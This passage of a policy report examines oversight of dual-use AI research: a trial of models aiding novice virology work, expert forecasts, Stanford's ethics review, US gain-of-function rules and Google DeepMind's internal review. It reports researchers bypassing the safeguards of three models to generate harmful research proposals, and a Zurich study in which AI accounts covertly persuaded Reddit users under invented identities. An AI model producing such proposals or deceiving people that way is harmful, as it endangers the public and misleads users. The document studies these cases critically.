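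The success rate for the manual part of this task was therefore up to 41% rather than 21%. Some failures that had looked like a lack of skill were due to bad advice from the models. The higher figure may overstate how well everyone else would have done, because people who chose the right materials may also have been better at laboratory work. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

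Such trials are slow compared with the release of new models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and helped with the trial, reports that it cost $1.9 million and required four people's full attention for more than a year. Companies launched four new leading models while it was under way, and they usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable. This would work for models on a company's own computers, where the company can tighten safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, but not for models with open weights.

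METR also warns that a trial may underestimate what people could do after more practice. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model find the fault. Participants' own impressions were also unreliable. Over the weeks, those without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while those with models became less impressed.

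### How well experts predicted the results

The laboratory trial was also a rare test of expert foresight. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group in the trial would complete the three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

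| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, with the biosecurity experts between them, though Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences uncertain. The virologists mainly overestimated beginners, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it. They were less wrong than the superforecasters about the relative effect of the models. Their median forecasts imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that models would double it.

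The predictions in an earlier exercise were wrong in the opposite direction. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's model o3 had already done it by April 2025.

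Models did well on a written test sooner than experts expected, but helped beginners at a laboratory bench less than expected. A reviewer can't correct for both errors by being more or less worried in general. The two exercises suggest asking experts about specific steps and checking their answers against trials of those steps.

Forecasts of disasters are much harder to check. In the earlier exercise, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists on the test. AI had matched them by the time of the laboratory trial, yet the median forecaster in the new group still put the risk for 2028 at about 0.3%. This suggests that people's answers to "what if" questions don't reliably predict what they will believe when the condition comes true, although the comparison is inexact because the groups and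 definitions differed somewhat.

A year without an epidemic provides hardly any evidence about whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, because such a year has a probability of 99.7% in the first case and 98.5% in the second. Forecasters therefore have to learn from intermediate results. After seeing the laboratory trial, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecast of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

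### Turning harmless papers into harmful proposals

Expert consultation is expensive, and a conference may receive thousands of papers, so it would help if language models could foresee harmful uses. In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could find harmful uses for other people's research. They picked 51 recent papers on language technology whose methods, data or tools looked open to misuse. They then bypassed the safeguards of GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Gemini-2.5-pro and had each model write one harmful research proposal based on each paper.

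All three models produced proposals that Hashemi and colleagues considered plausible and harmful. One proposal turned a tool for measuring bias in language models into a way to look for biases that people would not notice. The papers covered five areas of research, including ethics and fairness, and the models found possible misuses in all of them.

The same three models then graded every proposal from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness. They agreed most closely about harmfulness, but their overall scores differed considerably, averaging about 4.4 for GPT-4.1, 4.0 for Grok-3 and 3.7 for Gemini-2.5-pro. If a conference flagged every proposal that scored at least 4, GPT-4.1's scores would flag all the proposals written by GPT-4.1 and Grok-3, while Gemini-2.5-pro's would flag fewer than half. GPT-4.1's high scores were partly due to errors. In one case it recorded a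 dataset as present when the proposal had not named one, an omission both other models identified.

The models differed mainly in how strict they were, which a conference could partly correct by setting a separate threshold for each. Hashemi and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to models favouring their own work, but their average scores offer little support for this. GPT-4.1 scored its own proposals no higher than Grok-3's and slightly lower than Gemini-2.5-pro's.

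No human experts graded the proposals, so the experiment can't show how far models agree with people. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that human evaluation is essential. Nobody carried out the proposals either; the models only simulated the results. A plan that is plausible on paper may fail in practice, as the laboratory trial of beginners with very capable advisers showed. Models have improved a great deal since these three, so newer ones would probably write better proposals and might grade them more reliably.

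A greater limitation for reviewers is that the researchers selected all 51 papers for their potential for misuse and included no ordinary papers for comparison. If a model can invent a harmful use for almost anything, its success with a particular paper is very weak evidence that the paper needs attention. To be useful for screening, the model would have to score dangerous papers clearly higher than harmless ones.

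### Why most warnings would be false alarms

Even a good screening method produces many false alarms when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose a funder reviews 1,000 projects, of which 5 are dangerous. The review catches 80% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It therefore flags 4 dangerous projects and about 100 harmless ones, and misses one dangerous project. Only about one in 26 flagged projects is dangerous.

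The table shows how this changes with a better review.

| Review | Dangerous projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | 4 of 5 | about 100 | 4% |
| Catches all, wrongly flags 10% | 5 of 5 | about 100 | 5% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 4 of 5 | about 10 | 29% |
| Two independent reviews like the first, both of which must flag | about 3 of 5 | about 10 | 24% |

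Catching every dangerous project barely raises the share of flags that are correct, because almost all flags are on harmless projects. Reducing false alarms raises it much more. A second review removes most false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous projects through. The figures for two reviews assume that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they have similar training and have thought of the same misuses.

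Flags are also more likely to be correct when dangerous projects are more common in the group under review. If 50 of the 1,000 projects were dangerous, the original review would flag 40 of them and 95 harmless ones, so about 30% of its flags would be correct. This is a reason to concentrate review on particular kinds of work, such as experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Concentrating review helps less with computer vision, where a broad definition of surveillance covers most of the field, or with a general method whose harmful use nobody has imagined.

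All of these rates are invented for the example. No one knows what share of AI projects is dangerous, and the surveys and trials do not show how often real reviewers catch dangerous projects or flag harmless ones. The calculation is still useful for deciding what should follow a warning from a funder's review or an ethics flag at a conference. If each flagged project led to half a day's discussion with a specialist, the 104 flags would take 52 working days, a modest amount of time if one of the projects could cause a catastrophe. If the funder refused all 104, it would reject about 25 harmless projects for every dangerous one.

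## Review before the work starts: funders, universities and government rules

A warning can lead to a discussion only if someone reviews the project, and most university AI research begins without any ethics review. Institutional review boards (IRBs) can stop a study before it starts, but US rules leave most AI research outside their authority.

### Why most AI research never reaches an ethics committee

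An IRB's authority depends on the federal definition of a human subject, which the National Academies reprint in its 1981 and 1991 versions. The definition covers living people about whom a researcher obtains either data through intervention or interaction, or identifiable private information. Improving an algorithm usually involves neither. The drug-design program, the insecure-code experiment, the computer worm and the attack on RSA keys had no human subjects, so they would not have needed IRB approval.

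Even when a study involves people, the rules limit what the committee may consider. According to the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, an IRB should disregard "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. The laboratory trial of whether AI models help beginners with virology had human subjects, so under this provision a committee would ask whether the participants might hurt themselves, but not whether the results might encourage an attacker.

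Elisa Hurley, executive director of the research-ethics organisation PRIM&R, has asked whether regulators should remove the provision. She argues that a tool trained on data from an unequal society can reproduce the inequality wherever people apply it, and that the present rules require reviewers to ignore this. One reader replied that the rules already leave some room to consider such harm. An IRB must weigh a study's risks against the importance of the expected knowledge, and the reader argued that this importance is negative if the foreseeable result is that people go to prison or lose benefits. This argument is hard to reconcile with the explicit instruction to disregard long-range effects.

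The same reader also gave a good reason to keep the provision. A discussion at a PRIM&R meeting had suggested that some IRB staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. If a committee can refuse a study because of what politicians might do with the findings, it has a say in politics.

A federal advisory committee has proposed a smaller change. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* recommends that IRBs also reduce risks to people a study endangers without enrolling them. This would cover a pedestrian near a test of a self-driving car, but not someone the police later track with the car's vision software.

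Even research on what people write online often seems to go without ethics review. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 study of papers that used Reddit, which found that only 13.9% mentioned an institutional review board or anything similar.

### Stanford's review as a condition of funding

In 2020 Stanford University began requiring a separate review for AI research grants from its Institute for Human-Centered AI. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe how they designed the process and what happened in its first year in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*. They tied the review to funding because researchers need funding even when their work doesn't require approval from an institutional review board (IRB).

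Applicants submit a statement, usually a page or more, with their proposal. They describe the risks to the society the research is meant for, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. Then they set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain which design decisions put the principles into practice. The organisers ask them in the instructions to imagine that a company outside their control copies the work. The organisers added the part about principles because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

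The institute judges the proposals on scientific merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different field. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the applicants see the comments but not the rating. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, then clears some proposals and asks the other applicants to respond, more than once if necessary. The institute releases the money only when the process is complete. The panel can recommend against a grant as a last resort, but the institute makes the final decision.

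In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It sent back all six large-grant proposals and ten (29%) of the seed proposals. It eventually supported all 41.

The most useful finding for dual-use research is that, for 26 of the 35 seed proposals, the panel raised at least one risk that the applicants had not mentioned. Ten of the applicants' statements discussed dual use, and the panel raised new dual-use concerns about eight proposals. Nobody checked whether the risks the panel added were realistic.

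The panel was less successful at finding remedies. One team planned to build models that interpret remote-sensing data for environmental purposes, and recognised that an authoritarian state could use them for mass surveillance. The team argued that such states could already collect the data to train their own models, so the project would give them little uplift. The panel objected that the team had assumed this rather than shown it, but let the project proceed without a reply.

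Another team wanted to develop a noninvasive way to measure stress at work, and named oppressive employers among those who might misuse it. The panel asked for specific safeguards. The team replied with ways to protect its own data, but said little about what would happen once a company sold the technology. The panel eventually accepted a promise to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. These explanations may influence other researchers, but they wouldn't stop a manufacturer from leaving the features out.

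Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey afterwards. All were willing to go through the process again, some only if the funder required it, and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project. Of the six respondents whose proposals the panel had sent back, four (67%) said it had influenced their design.

Interviews with 16 researchers showed a more modest effect. Four named something concrete they had changed, and one of them was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six said it was too early to tell but expected an effect, five saw none, and one said the advice had come after the data were collected. Several wanted more guidance, because the panel had listed possible problems without indicating how serious they were. Most of those asked thought the panel should be able to reject an especially troubling proposal. The engineers were more hesitant,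 and one worried that grants would come to depend on a score for "societal good".

### Five years later, and the missing comparison group

By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI (2024) drew on this experience in a letter to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of US academic research. Stanford HAI recommended that reviewers consider a technology in the setting where people will use it. For example, a program that diagnoses cancer raises a particular concern in a country where an insurer might use its output to deny a claim. The letter also noted that researchers without training in ethics need examples and specific questions, as the first interviewees had said.

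One team proposed a tool to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, and an example in the instructions led them to see that someone could use it to find poisons. Ekins said this possibility had never occurred to his drug-design company. The team promised to publicise the tool's intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel asked for stronger measures. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for help. The panel's organisers began to develop a framework for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

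The letter reports that deliberate misuse came up as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects. A risk raised this often doesn't help identify the dangerous projects, but this matters less at Stanford, where raising a risk usually leads to a conversation.

The organisers advise the foundation to build on its existing process. It already asks applicants how their work could benefit society, and could ask about harm in the same place. Adding one or two suitable reviewers to an existing panel would probably take less time than creating a new panel.

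All of this evidence comes from people who ran the review or received money through it. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand, and that a few people had applied because they liked the idea of an ethics review. The survey also included nobody who had lost a grant over ethics, because the panel supported every proposal. Without similar projects that skipped the review to compare against, we can't tell how many of the changes would have happened anyway as researchers talked to colleagues and refined their plans.

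A funder could test whether the review affects research plans by requiring it for a randomly chosen half of its grants. Experts who didn't know which projects had been reviewed could then compare the final plans. The funder could also send the same proposal to two panels to see whether they raised the same concerns. The Stanford team has suggested this second test but did not run it in the first year.

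Even this would measure whether plans improved rather than whether misuse fell. Suppose five in every 1,000 projects were dangerous, the invented rate used earlier to illustrate false alarms. On average, 160 proposals would then contain 0.8 dangerous projects, and the chance that they contained none would be about 45%. One university reviews too few proposals to show whether ethics review prevents rare disasters.

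### Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The Stanford panel can delay a grant if applicants ignore it, but a University of Zurich committee had no such power over an experiment on people who didn't know they were taking part.

From November 2024 to March 2025, Zurich researchers tested whether language models could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, and the researchers counted how often users marked one as having changed their view, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. In one version, a second model inferred a user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts so that the first could tailor its argument. The accounts also used invented identities, including a survivor of sexual assault,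 a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

Ho (2025) reported in the Washington Post that the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the planned study in 2024, as one of four in a project on reducing political polarisation. According to the university's account in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. These were only recommendations, and the university held the researchers responsible for their own work.

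*The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025) describes how the researchers ran the study without users' consent and against the rules. The forum's moderators also complained, in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that the team had changed the experiment without first going back to the committee. Telling users that they were arguing with a machine would have weakened the test, which may be why the team didn't. The researchers said in their defence that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. Samia Hurst, a Swiss bioethicist interviewed by Horizons, says that study participants have to know about the risks even when these are low.

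Users learned about the experiment from the moderators in April 2025, after it was over. The moderators had already asked the university to prevent publication, and the university had replied that the project yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. Retraction Watch's first report, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), says the university still stood by its approval, although it had given the principal investigator a warning. As the criticism spread, Reddit announced formal legal demands. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers decided not to publish, and that the committee intended to review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities.

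The committee identified the main problems before the experiment began, but the researchers did not follow its advice. A binding condition or a check halfway through would have given them a much stronger reason to do so. However, all three recommendations concerned the study's justification and its treatment of the forum. Enforcing them would have protected Reddit's users, but it would not have addressed the dual-use question of what a propagandist could learn from a test of which machine-written arguments work best.

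### US rules for dangerous biology

The United States government now refuses to fund a whole class of biology experiments. On 5 May 2025, the day before a 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that make a virus, bacterium or other biological agent more dangerous (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). Officials paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

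The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months late. It lists seven outcomes that make research dangerous if they could have serious consequences for society, including making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, and recreating one that is extinct. A team could not use federal money today to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus.

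| Type of life-science research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of one of the seven outcomes | Prohibited |
| Could potentially lead to one of them | Allowed if an independent body finds that it falls outside the ban |
| Takes place in a listed country, or abroad under a listed institution or person | Prohibited |
| Other risky research abroad | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and of local oversight |
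| Purely computational | Not prohibited, unless a listed country, institution or person is involved |

Before applying for money, researchers must state in writing whether their project could be dangerous. If it could, they and a university committee of at least five experts weigh its risks and benefits. A single national body then reviews the projects that an agency is considering for funding, and aims to finish each review within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers reported no concern.

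The policy covers unexpected results, such as the virulence of the Australian mouse virus. If an experiment may have met the definition of dangerous research, the researcher must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report such a result can lead to a ban of up to five years on federal life-science funding. A false alarm leads only to paperwork and delay. Researchers therefore have good reason to report anything doubtful, and the national body may spend much of its time on harmless projects.

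Earlier US policies relied on a limited list of pathogens. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change to an approach based on the possible consequences of the research. The new approach answers Hähnel's objection that no list is ever complete, but with a list, researchers could at least check whether their pathogen was on it. The policy counts an outcome as a potential one if relevant experts would give it a "non-trivial likelihood", so experts who disagree about the likelihood will also disagree about whether the rule applies.

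SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will complicate matters. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, told Huxiu's source that the policy could be too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy's purpose was to chill all research related to infectious disease. The pause on tuberculosis projects lends her criticism some support, since the disease spreads slowly and is treatable.

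In late 2026 the system was still in transition. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the main US funder of medical research, kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency issued its guidance and the review body existed. Counting from the policy's date, the government gave itself until 18 October to create the body and until 17 November to publish the guidance. Universities had until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees.

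### Whether the rules reach computer models

In its 2024 policy, the US government gave voluntary guidance on computer models. It encouraged institutions to oversee computational research, whoever paid for it, if the resulting model could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen or a new toxin. It asked them to consider whether to do the research at all and how to share the results.

Under the 2026 policy, a scientist may use federal money to write a program that designs new biological agents. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make one of those agents. For the computational work, the policy calls for a group of officials to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration is also promoting AI in biotechnology through its Genesis Mission, a programme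 to speed up research.

There is a reasonable case for reviewing only laboratory work. It leaves researchers free to use protein-structure predictors and similar tools, and the trial with beginners suggested that physical work remains a serious obstacle. The weakness is that if a federally funded team releases its model's weights, someone with no connection to US funding can make what the model designs. The policy counts an information hazard among the serious consequences that can make research with a biological agent dangerous, but it does not apply the same test to software that could spread equally dangerous information.

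Privately funded research is another gap. Institutions that take federal life-science funds must check all their research for dangerous projects, including work that someone else pays for, and report what they find. Those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to do something equivalent, and warned that they may otherwise find it harder to get federal money later. An AI company that doesn't want federal money can ignore this. The White House's 2025 executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, called for a strategy within 180 days for research without federal funding. The 2026 policy still describes that as something for officials to explore, and says that a complete ban would need legislation.

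Screening orders for synthetic DNA could cover some of what the funding rules miss, because many people who want to turn a design into an organism have to order the DNA from a supplier. Nextgov reported that in June 2026 technology executives and scientists, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, asked lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for online orders. Such a law would apply to customers regardless of who funds them, but it would not cover dangerous chemicals like those the drug-design program generated.

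### Projects that AI agents propose

Stanford's statement and the US government's written declaration both come from a person who plans the research and can answer for it. AI agents can now generate a hypothesis, plan an experiment and carry it out with little supervision. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that the cost of producing such ideas is approaching zero, while testing them in the physical world remains expensive. A panel in which two professors read every proposal could not keep up with a hundredfold rise in proposals, even if a first check by staff halved the professors' load, as Bernstein and colleagues thought it might.

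*Agentic Economies*, a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes infrastructure to guard against malicious use and to track accountability and liability as people and agents pass tasks to one another, sometimes across several institutions. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls for complete provenance, meaning a record of where each hypothesis, decision and result came from. It also lists moral responsibility among the areas where human scientists are still better. A reviewer could use the provenance record to see why an agent had chosen a dangerous experiment, but a person would still have to decide whether to allow it. The US biology rules already take a similar approach by defining a principal investigator as a person and requiring that person's written declaration.

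Because physical tests are expensive, a practical time for review may be just before a test. An agent can produce thousands of ideas, but it needs a laboratory, materials and money to test one, and whoever supplies these can ask for a review first. Reviewers would then see only the ideas that someone was prepared to pay to test. This would work much less well for software such as the computer worm, because an agent with access to enough computers could have the idea, write the code and test it before a review panel met.

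## What AI companies disclose about their internal review

An AI company can require a review before a project uses its computers, and it controls the resulting paper and product, so its reviewers could step in at any point. Outsiders know little about how often they do. The evidence comes from what companies publish about themselves and what current and former employees tell journalists. Companies tend to describe cases that turned out well, and employees who talk to the press are often unhappy. Many news articles also repeat one original report, so several articles may amount to one piece of evidence. Both kinds of evidence are most plentiful for Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory.

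### How DeepMind reviewed AlphaFold

In September 2022, DeepMind described its review process in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022). An Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to examine projects, papers and collaborations. Its members included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, engineers, and experts in safety, security and policy. Unlike the institutional review boards (IRBs) that approve research on human subjects, the committee could consider how other people might use a result, which IRBs should disregard under US rules.

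The committee regularly suggested research that should "change or slow", and picked out projects that needed outside advice. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues did not say that the committee could stop a project, or explain how it chose what to examine. It met every two weeks, or about 26 times a year, and DeepMind has since said that it publishes hundreds of papers annually. Even at 260 papers a year, the committee would have had ten to review per meeting, as well as projects and collaborations, so it must have read most papers quickly or seen only a selection.

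The main example in the 2022 account is AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape. In 2020 DeepMind was preparing for CASP, a contest to predict protein structures that laboratories have only just worked out. The team realised that AlphaFold might solve the problem of structure prediction, and began to ask what biologists and others would do with it. The team consulted more than 30 outside experts in fields such as biology, biosecurity, bioethics and human rights.

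DeepMind says it was cautious at first, but discussions with experts convinced it that AlphaFold "would not make it meaningfully easier to cause harm with proteins", because many practical barriers would remain. It also came to believe that future advances would need careful evaluation. Many of the experts argued for free and widespread access.

The experts also gave advice that had little to do with misuse. DeepMind had considered leaving out AlphaFold's low-confidence predictions, but the experts advised keeping them with clear labels, and DeepMind agreed. According to TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023), this was useful because low confidence turned out to be a good sign that a protein has no fixed shape.

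The committee endorsed publishing two papers in *Nature*, releasing the code as open source and providing a free database. The database held more than 200 million predicted structures by the time of the 2022 account.

The judgement about harm is plausible, but the account doesn't name the experts, record any disagreement among them or define "meaningfully". Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no misuse so far. That is weak evidence, because DeepMind can't see how people use code they have downloaded, and a weapons programme would not report its use to the company.

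DeepMind also consulted the experts late, when AlphaFold was close to working, so in practice the review could affect how it was released but not whether it was built. Five employees wrote the account, which describes one of the company's greatest successes. A description of a project that the committee had slowed or ended would be more informative, but DeepMind did not give one.

DeepMind was less open with AlphaFold 3, which appeared in 2024 and also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. At first, scientists could use it only through a website that limited what they could submit. DeepMind released the code for academic use about six months later, after scientists protested that they could not check the work. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the website as a way to broaden access. Such a website can make misuse harder, but it also protected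 the business of DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses the technology to develop drugs. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason influenced DeepMind's decision.

### A council that advises

*Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (Belias, 2024), a set of slides from DeepMind's head of product policy, describes a Responsibility and Safety Council that evaluates research, projects and collaborations. DeepMind calls the council "longstanding", so it may be the earlier committee under a new name. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility, co-chair it. A separate council led by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, considers extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems with roughly human-level abilities in every area.

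DeepMind describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as "advising and partnering with" its teams, and does not mention any power to refuse projects. The council may have more influence than this suggests, because advice from a chief operating officer is hard to ignore. But TNW's interview with Ibrahim describes her job as overseeing business operations and growth, with a strong focus on responsible AI, so she has reasons both to support and to oppose a project that is risky but profitable.

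The council judges projects against Google's AI Principles, which the company can change. In 2022, DeepMind's own principles listed things it would not pursue, including weapons and certain kinds of surveillance technology. Google's principles had a similar list until the company removed it in February 2025, so the council could now approve a project that it would have had to reject before.

Judging by the published documents, DeepMind's reviewers can only advise on the research behind a model, but they can refuse to approve its release. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at DeepMind that "approves model releases", so it can presumably withhold approval. Above it is an AGI Futures Council of senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which gives recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities.

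### The six-month embargo

DeepMind does stop some papers, though apparently for other reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to TNW's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead in AI. All the accounts below draw on that one Financial Times report.

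According to a summary by Joshua Berkowitz, DeepMind could now hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for up to six months, and researchers had to convince several people that a paper deserved publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that some papers never came out, including ones that contained sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, or compared it unfavourably with its competitors. The company also sometimes blocked papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, to avoid appearing hostile. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* names OpenAI as one of these competitors.

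In 2017 Google published the Transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, and its rivals built their businesses on it. A current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now", according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, but said that it still published hundreds of papers a year and that telling researchers early what they could publish saved them wasted effort. This reasonably answers the complaint about bureaucracy, but it doesn't address the claim that the company held back unflattering results.

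Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told TNW that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Her company makes AI tools for scientists and benefits from open research, so she has a stake in the issue. The embargo seems aimed at generative AI, and a protein predictor might not count as strategic. But DeepMind had already been cautious with one biology model, AlphaFold 3.

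None of the reported reasons for the embargo was to prevent misuse. A six-month delay might still prevent some misuse by giving defenders time to prepare, but only if someone tells them about the result. When a paper describes a vulnerability, delay can even help attackers, because people keep using the affected system without knowing they are exposed. DeepMind still publishes some research on vulnerabilities, such as its attacks on old RSA keys, though those attacks didn't embarrass Google or a competitor.

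The embargo may also affect which research people choose to do. A former scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and the newspaper's sources said teams working on Gemini got more resources than teams doing research. Fortune (2026) later reported that some researchers saw the focus on Gemini as displacing the open-ended science that had attracted academics to DeepMind. If so, the company will produce fewer results with unforeseeable uses, good or bad. It will also have fewer people who work far enough from the product to criticise it comfortably.

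### Moving the responsibility team

In August 2026, Pichai, who runs Google, and Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, announced changes at the laboratory in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and "research autonomy" under Koray Kavukcuoglu, the first-named author of the AlphaFold account, and denied that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California.

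Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported, citing an internal email, that Google was moving DeepMind's responsibility team of roughly 90 people into its global affairs organisation, which runs lobbying and public policy (summarised in Drecksler, 2026, *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*). The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the move as part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

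Members of the team told managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but the company turned them down. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports a related fear that the team would become worse at detecting threats. Google answered that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

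Google's own earlier reasoning supports the staff on the value of being close to the models. In April 2024, *Building for our AI future* announced that the company was moving responsible-AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The people who moved in 2024 may not be the ones who moved out in 2026, but if being close to the models helps a team find problems, moving out presumably makes that harder.

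It is less clear whether moving testers to a lobbying department makes them more independent. Testers who report to the head of a laboratory may feel pressure to approve its models on time. Having them report elsewhere could relieve that pressure, just as auditors usually report to someone other than the people they audit. But a lobbying department has to defend the company's products to governments, so a finding that a new model helps people plan attacks is awkward for its managers too.

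Google had earlier broken up a team of about 30 people that reviewed projects against its AI Principles. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that 90% of its members moved to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services and also belongs to global affairs. Some of the article's sources said nobody had told them how the reviews would continue. A spokesperson also declined to say, but described the change as a sign of Google's commitment to responsible AI.

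The staff's fears about the 2026 move are so far predictions. Google could test them by recording how early the team gets access to each new model and how often its findings change a release. If the team gets access later after September 2026 than it did before, the staff's prediction about access was correct.

### Safety, secrecy and reputation in one review

In 2020, a dispute arose at Google over a review process that also protected the company's image. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before studying topics such as face analysis, sentiment analysis, or the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation. Google also continued its usual check of finished papers for trade secrets.

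The long list of topics in Insurance Journal's version of the story, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), includes location data, home security and self-driving vehicles, but also the oil industry, insurance, China, Israel, religion and bias in Google's own services. Some of these make sense as topics for a dual-use review. Software that sorts faces by race or tracks people's locations is useful for surveillance, and a team can change its plans most easily if it discusses them before the project starts. It is harder to see how a study of bias in Google's services would endanger the public.

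Google's internal explanation did not separate ethical concerns from risks to the company. The Reuters reporters, Dave and Dastin, quote a page for research staff which warned that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". A reviewer who followed it could use the same form to object to a paper because it might help a stalker or because it might cause trouble with a regulator.

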